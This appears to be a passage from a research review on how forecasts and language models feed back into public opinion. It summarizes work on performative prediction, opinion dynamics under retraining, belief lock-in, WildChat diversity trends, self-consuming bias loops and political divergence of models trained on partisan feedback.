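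The value of this guarantee depends on what "valid" means. The weakest definition requires only that forecasts and results be equal on average, and one of the algorithms Perdomo uses can satisfy it with absurd forecasts. If this is its only test, the algorithm publishes 100 percent whenever past results add up to at least as much as past forecasts, and 0 percent otherwise. In our election, publishing 100 percent produces a result of 62 percent, and publishing 0 percent produces 42 percent. The algorithm publishes 100 percent about 52.5 percent of the time, so forecasts and results both average 52.5 percent, although every forecast is wrong by at least 38 points.

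Perdomo therefore uses a stricter standard called multicalibration, which also compares forecasts with results within different groups of people and at different forecast levels. The algorithm in the example would fail this standard, because results average only 62 when it forecasts 100.

However, even multicalibrated forecasts can be nearly useless. Perdomo imagines forecasting an event such as a candidate winning. The true probability is 1 point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and 1 point lower if it is above 50. No single forecast is correct, but if a forecaster chooses at random between 50 and 50.1 percent, the true probabilities are 51 and 49.1, so the forecast and the true probability both average 50.05. These forecasts pass any test that treats almost identical forecasts almost alike, as long as the two forecasts are close enough together.

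The forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, since the forecaster always gives about the same probability and the candidate wins about half the time. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the average squared error is about 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50 percent for a fair coin. The forecaster in this example would be most accurate by deciding the election. Announcing a certain win would make the true probability of a win 99 percent and reduce the average squared error to 0.01, and announcing a certain defeat would be equally accurate.

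Perdomo's method is also better suited to predictions about many individuals, such as patients or pupils, than to national elections. The paper's general worst-case bound requires roughly 25,000 rounds to guarantee with 95 percent confidence that the average forecast is within 5 points of the average result, though a forecaster would usually need far fewer. But national elections are years apart, and the method assumes that people respond to a given forecast the same way every time. Voters who have just seen a forecaster fail may trust the next forecast less.

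### Why a valid forecast does not measure undisturbed opinion

Perdomo notes that data from a successful forecaster can make it seem as if the forecasts had no influence. In the election example, a forecast of 52.5 percent followed by a result of 52.5 percent could mean that the forecaster perfectly measured opinion that never moved, or that support would have been 52 percent without the forecast and publishing it added half a point. A campaign that wants to know how many votes it will get can use the 52.5 percent figure in either case, but someone who wants to know what the public would have thought without the forecast needs the 52 percent figure in the second case.

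A single election is not enough to tell the two explanations apart, because it provides only one result and there are two unknowns, *u* and *k*. Every row in the table fits the same forecast of 56 percent and result of 53.2 percent.

| Response coefficient (*k*) | Support without the forecast (%) | Original error of the forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 52.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 50.8 | 5.2 |
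| 0.6 | 49.6 | 6.4 |

In the last row, the candidate would have lost a two-way race without the forecast.

Researchers can use an estimate of *k* from a randomized experiment to work backwards from the result to what support would have been without the forecast. The 95 percent confidence interval from Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment corresponds to values of *k* from about 0.07 to 0.22. If the same range applied here, support without the forecast would have been between 51.9 and 52.8 percent.

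## What happens when models learn from opinions they have influenced

If a developer keeps retraining a language model on what people say, the model learns partly from opinions it has already influenced. People also influence one another between updates. *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) combines these effects in a mathematical model of an online platform that predicts its users' opinions.

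### Adding retraining to peer influence

Wu and colleagues start from the Friedkin–Johnsen formula, which Tsirtsis and colleagues also used to study AI-edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues kept the AI's edits the same throughout, but Wu and colleagues let the platform learn. Each period has three steps.

First, the platform shows person *i* content based on its prediction *f*ᵢ of their opinion. The person begins the period with a mixture of that prediction and *u*ᵢ, the opinion they would hold without any influence:

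*s*ᵢ = (1 − βᵢ)*u*ᵢ + βᵢ*f*ᵢ.

People then talk to their contacts in several rounds, and the Friedkin–Johnsen formula applies with *s*ᵢ as the original opinion:

*x*ᵢ(*k* + 1) = (1 − αᵢ)*s*ᵢ + αᵢ Σ *W*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ(*k*).

Finally, the platform observes the resulting opinions and retrains. In the simplest version, it learns them perfectly, so its prediction for each person in the next period is that person's opinion at the end of the current one. Here β is the weight people give to the platform, α is the weight they give to their contacts, and *W* divides α equally among the contacts.

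Suppose two friends have undisturbed opinions of 20 and 80 on a 100-point scale, and each gives the other's opinion a weight of 20 percent. Without a platform, they settle at 30 and 70. If a platform then predicts 30 and 70, and the friends give its predictions a weight of 50 percent, they start the next period at 25 and 75, and talking brings them to about 33 and 67. The platform learns these new opinions, and the process repeats until the friends settle at 35 and 65.

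| Weight on the prediction (%) | Where the friends settle | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 and 70 | 40 |
| 14 | 31 and 69 | 38 |
| 50 | 35 and 65 | 30 |
| 90 | 45 and 55 | 10 |
| 99 | 49 and 51 | 1 |

Once the friends' opinions have settled, the predictions match them exactly, so testing their accuracy would reveal no error. The predictions bring the friends' opinions together by carrying each period's compromise into the next. Without the platform, the friends would start every period at 20 and 80 again.

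The average stays at 50 in every row. Wu and colleagues prove that this is true of any network where everyone has the same number of contacts and the same weights, and that disagreement always shrinks as β rises. People reach full consensus only as β approaches 100 percent, when their undisturbed opinions no longer count.

### Influence between strangers

A platform can also let one person's choices affect what a stranger sees. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* gives the example of a shopper who looks at five products and buys a laptop. A stranger who later looks at the same five may see a recommendation for that laptop.

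Opinions can spread in the same way if the platform observes only some people and predicts the average for everyone else. Suppose it observes 100 people and one of them moves from 0 to 100. The average rises by 1 point, and an unobserved person who gives the prediction a weight of 20 percent moves by 0.2 points, even if they ignore everybody they know.

Wu and colleagues also consider a platform that pushes one person towards a fixed opinion. This affects people who never listen to the platform, because they listen to others who do, and the effect grows as the platform retrains on the changed opinions. An experiment that measures only the initial effect could therefore underestimate the eventual effect.

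### Opinions on smoking in an online network

To try the theory on a realistic network, Wu and colleagues took 2,163 connected users of the social network Pokec and scored the statements about smoking in their profiles. The friendships and initial opinions were real, but the researchers used formulas to simulate everything after that. They compared perfect prediction with three cruder methods (an average, a linear regression and a small neural network), which learned from 80 percent of the users and predicted the rest. Over 30 rounds of retraining, disagreement almost disappeared with all four.

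This result depends heavily on the chosen weights. Users gave the platform's predictions an average weight of about 90 percent, so their own undisturbed opinions had little influence. In Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment, support moved by only about 0.14 points for each one-point change in the published poll figure. That figure doesn't measure quite the same thing as the weight, but with a weight of 14 percent, the gap between the two friends would narrow only from 40 to 38 points.

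### What would have to hold for a simulated poll

The theory applies to a language model that simulates polls only if people move towards the published figure, as they do in Wu and colleagues' formula, which averages old and new opinions. Under this formula, someone whose support for a policy is 80 out of 100 would move down after seeing a prediction of 60. If there is a bandwagon effect, the same person might instead move up after reading that 60 percent of the public agrees. An accurate poll could then change the average opinion, which stays the same in the example of the two friends.

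A poll also gives everyone the same figure, whereas the platform makes a separate prediction for each person. A shared figure could bring people together faster. If both friends saw the average of 50 and gave it a weight of 50 percent, they would settle at 40 and 60 instead of 35 and 65.

The theory also assumes that the platform measures current opinion without error and that nothing else changes people's minds. Language models learn from older text and surveys, and their estimates contain errors. How far a constant error moved opinion would depend on how strongly people responded, as in the invented election. News and personal experience would also keep changing the opinions that Wu and colleagues hold fixed.

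### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a feedback loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief. In its formal model, people estimate an unknown quantity, such as the share of the public that supports a policy. In each round, everyone makes a new, imprecise observation and tells a language model what they now believe. The language model combines these beliefs with its own and reports the result back to them. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they said earlier.

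Let λ₁ be the weight the language model gives to each person's belief, λ₂ the weight people give to the language model's, and *N* the number of participants, counting the language model as one. Every two rounds, the old evidence in circulation is multiplied by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is below 1, everyone eventually arrives at the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while new observations add up at a steady rate. The errors in the earliest observations then keep almost all their influence, and the group settles on a wrong value. With 100 people and one language model, weights of just over 0.1 push the product above 1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

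Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but whether it is weak depends on how the language model combines what people tell it. If it gives each of the 100 people a weight of 1/100, the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the language model more than themselves. The theorem also gives no estimate of how wrong the final belief will be. The average of 100 independent observations is typically off by a tenth as much as a single observation, so a group could lock in a belief very close to the truth. A misleading news story that everyone had read would do more harm, because the resulting errors would not cancel out.

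### One hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues next ran a simulation that used conversations instead of equations. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and the adviser they consulted. The simulated people started with views from Reddit's "Change My View" forum on four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the adviser read everybody's views and summarised them, and the simulated people revised their own. On all four subjects, views gathered near one end of the scale.

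The experiment is weak evidence about real people because it uses simulated respondents to study how language models affect human opinion. Barrie and Cerina found that simulated respondents' opinions fit together too well, and the experiment's 100 copies of one model may also agree too easily. The copies also received instructions on how much to trust the adviser, and they received no new evidence from outside.

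The direction of the change is also hard to explain by feedback alone. The average view on one subject, Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, rose from 0.5, near the middle of the scale, to around 0.9. Repeated averaging would have left it near 0.5, so the way GPT-4.1 Nano summarised or revised the views probably pushed them to one side.

### Diversity in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website over about a year. They predicted that people's messages would become less diverse over time, and that the trend in diversity would turn downwards whenever a new version of GPT replaced an old one.

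They used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup", and arranged them in a tree of broader and narrower clusters. The main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. For two concepts drawn at random from people's messages, let *S* be the size of the smallest cluster that contains both, and let *T* be the size of the whole tree. The measure, called lineage diversity, is

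*D* = 1 − log(average of *T*/*S*)/log *T*.

In a tree of a million concepts, *D* is 1 if no two concepts share a cluster smaller than the whole tree, 0.5 if every pair shares a cluster of 1,000, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

The researchers used a regression kink design to study the updates. They fitted one curve to diversity before each update and another after it, then tested whether the slope changed abruptly on that date. Most other influences, such as growth in the number of users, change gradually, so they should not cause an abrupt change in slope.

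On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards by a statistically significant amount at all three updates with enough data. The result for one GPT-3.5 update held on all the alternative measures, but the result for a later one was significant on only two of six. Overall, diversity in the main analysis fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5.

The paper shows the size of these bends only in graphs, but a separate analysis of the most active 1 percent of users gives some idea of scale. It compared each person's messages before and after updates, controlling for date, language, conversation length and other factors. All six measures fell with each additional update, and two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline in the main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07). Topic entropy, which is higher when messages are spread more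 evenly over topics, did fall significantly, but the change was small, at about a seventh of the residual standard deviation per update.

### Other explanations for the fall in diversity

The mix of users may have changed, because people who find a chatbot unhelpful tend to leave and new people arrive with different interests. The analysis of heavy users largely deals with this problem, but its results are weaker. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed individual WildChat users and counted the different purposes and subject areas in each quarter of their time on the site. People with low or medium activity explored more over time, while the most active showed no significant change. These categories are much broader than Qiu and colleagues' moral and political concepts, so both results could be right, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found no sign that individuals were generally narrowing their use.

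People may also have changed what they used each model for. If they moved specialised work from one version of GPT to another, the diversity of messages could rise for one version and fall for the other even if people's opinions stayed the same. Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the large differences on moral and political subjects.

Repetitive tasks could also distort the results because lineage diversity is very sensitive to them. If a tenth of all mentions in a million-concept tree are of one concept and the rest are completely unrelated, about 1 percent of random pairs are identical, which lowers *D* from 1 to about 0.33. One automated program that repeatedly sends the same kind of request could therefore make a varied set of messages look uniform. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that seemed to come from such programs. Putting them back strengthened the evidence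 for both predictions, so any automated use that escaped the filter would also push the results in the predicted direction.

A new model can also change how people write. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that WildChat users' phrasing had stabilized by their last sessions with GPT-3.5, then shifted when they switched to GPT-4, much as it does when people first try a chatbot. Reducing messages to concepts should remove many differences in wording, but people who learn to write shorter prompts will also mention fewer concepts.

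Conceptual diversity measures which subjects people mention, not which side they take, so even a real fall in it would not show that people's opinions had become more alike. If every user discussed abortion, the result would be the same whether they all agreed or split evenly.

The kink design cannot separate these explanations, because an update changes a model's abilities, style and training data all at once. Qiu and colleagues are not certain why the drops occurred. They suggest randomized experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some people.

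### When some groups supply less data

The loop could also change whose opinions a model learns. If a model serves one group badly, members of that group may stop using it and leave less data for the next version. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how this would affect the model.

In one experiment, the researchers trained language models to continue news articles. The initial data contained 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles. To simulate the left-leaning side gradually withdrawing, they reduced its share on a fixed schedule over three further generations of the model. Some versions learned from real articles and others from continuations written by the previous generation. A separate program then classified the political leaning of the models' continuations of 1,000 new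 articles. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

| Training data for later generations | Right-leaning at the start (%) | After three generations, updating the latest model (%) | After three generations, retraining the original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real articles | 56 | 60 | 61 |
| The model's own continuations | 56 | 71 | 65 |

The left-leaning share fell in both rows. With real articles, this drop moved the model by only 4 or 5 points, so most of the 15-point rise in the worst case came from training on the model's own text. The training method also mattered, because a developer who keeps updating the latest model builds on its existing bias.

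Wang and colleagues measured a second kind of bias, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard mathematics problems, in models trained on both. The gap narrowed over the generations because overall accuracy declined. A pollster who checked only whether a simulation was equally accurate for all groups could similarly mistake a general decline for progress.

No users took part in these experiments, so the results do not show that people leave when a model serves them badly. Such departures could matter for simulated opinion because models have repeatedly misjudged Republicans and Black adults. If members of these groups also contributed less text or answered fewer surveys, later models would have less information to correct the mistakes.

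### How much human data is enough

Developers can weaken the loop by adding data that a model did not write. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) found that fresh data slowed the loss of diversity in a model trained on its own output but did not stop it. In Wang and colleagues' news experiment, keeping the data from earlier generations also slowed the growth of bias without reversing it.

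*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which users choose which outputs the next model learns from. Suppose a model writes posts in pairs, and half of its posts support a policy while half oppose it. When a pair contains one of each, users choose the supportive post 60 percent of the time. If each new model learns only from the chosen posts, the supportive share rises to 55 percent, then 60, then 65, and eventually approaches 100. If half the training data always comes from a fixed set of human posts that are evenly split on the policy, the share settles at about 55 percent.

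In Wei and colleagues' full model, users also come to like what they see most often. A position with a large enough early lead can then take over completely, even if a different position would have won from another starting point. With enough fixed human data, the system reaches the same final state from any starting point.

Data that models haven't influenced is harder to find for public opinion, because models may already have influenced the people interviewed now, and surveys from before 2022 don't cover later events.

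### Models that learn from different audiences

In Wu and colleagues' theory, a single platform makes its users' opinions more alike. Several competing models could instead diverge if each learns from a different audience. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) studied this possibility in three stages.

The study started from an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among four AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Participants' politics predicted their choice even when they earned money for accurate answers.

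The researchers then trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback based on Pew survey results. One model in each pair learned from an audience of 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and the other from the reverse. They tested both models on 160 new questions that divide the parties.

| Model | New questions answered differently by the two copies (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41 |
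| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 12 |

In all five runs with each model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. Some of the disagreement between copies may be random variation from training, but chance would not keep shifting the answers in the same political direction. The experiment used an extreme mix of users and strong training to make an effect visible. With gentler training, Qwen's copies disagreed on only 3 percent of the questions and Mistral's on 4 percent.

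Finally, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models, using response strengths based on the two experiments. Small initial differences between the models could grow as each model attracted a politically distinct audience and learned from it. Whether this happened depended on how clearly users perceived the differences and how strongly the models responded to feedback. The experimental results were compatible with either outcome. Giving all the models the same pooled feedback largely prevented them from diverging.

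If this happened in practice, people who used the same model might become more alike in their opinions, while groups that used different models might grow further apart. Pollsters could detect this by asking people which model they use.

### The missing study

Törnberg and colleagues came close to testing a complete loop, but they did not test whether people respond to the differences their training produced, or measure any change in people's political opinions. The Norwegian experiment by Arnesen and colleagues showed people poll results and fed their answers into the next poll, but it did not involve a language model. Nobody appears to have published a study that follows the whole loop, from a simulated poll to a change in human opinion, a later survey, and a model trained on that survey.

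Researchers could in principle study this feedback loop by showing one random group a simulated poll figure that is 20 points too high and another an accurate one. They would then survey both groups, train a separate copy of a model on each group's answers, and show new participants each copy's next estimate.

The main obstacle is the number of people needed. At Rothschild and Malhotra's rate, the 20-point error would move opinion by 2.8 points. On a question that splits the public about evenly, detecting this shift with 80 percent probability takes about 5,000 people per group. If each copy learned its group's opinion exactly, the next two published figures would differ by 2.8 points, which would make opinion differ by only about 0.4 points. Detecting that second shift would take roughly 255,000 people per group.
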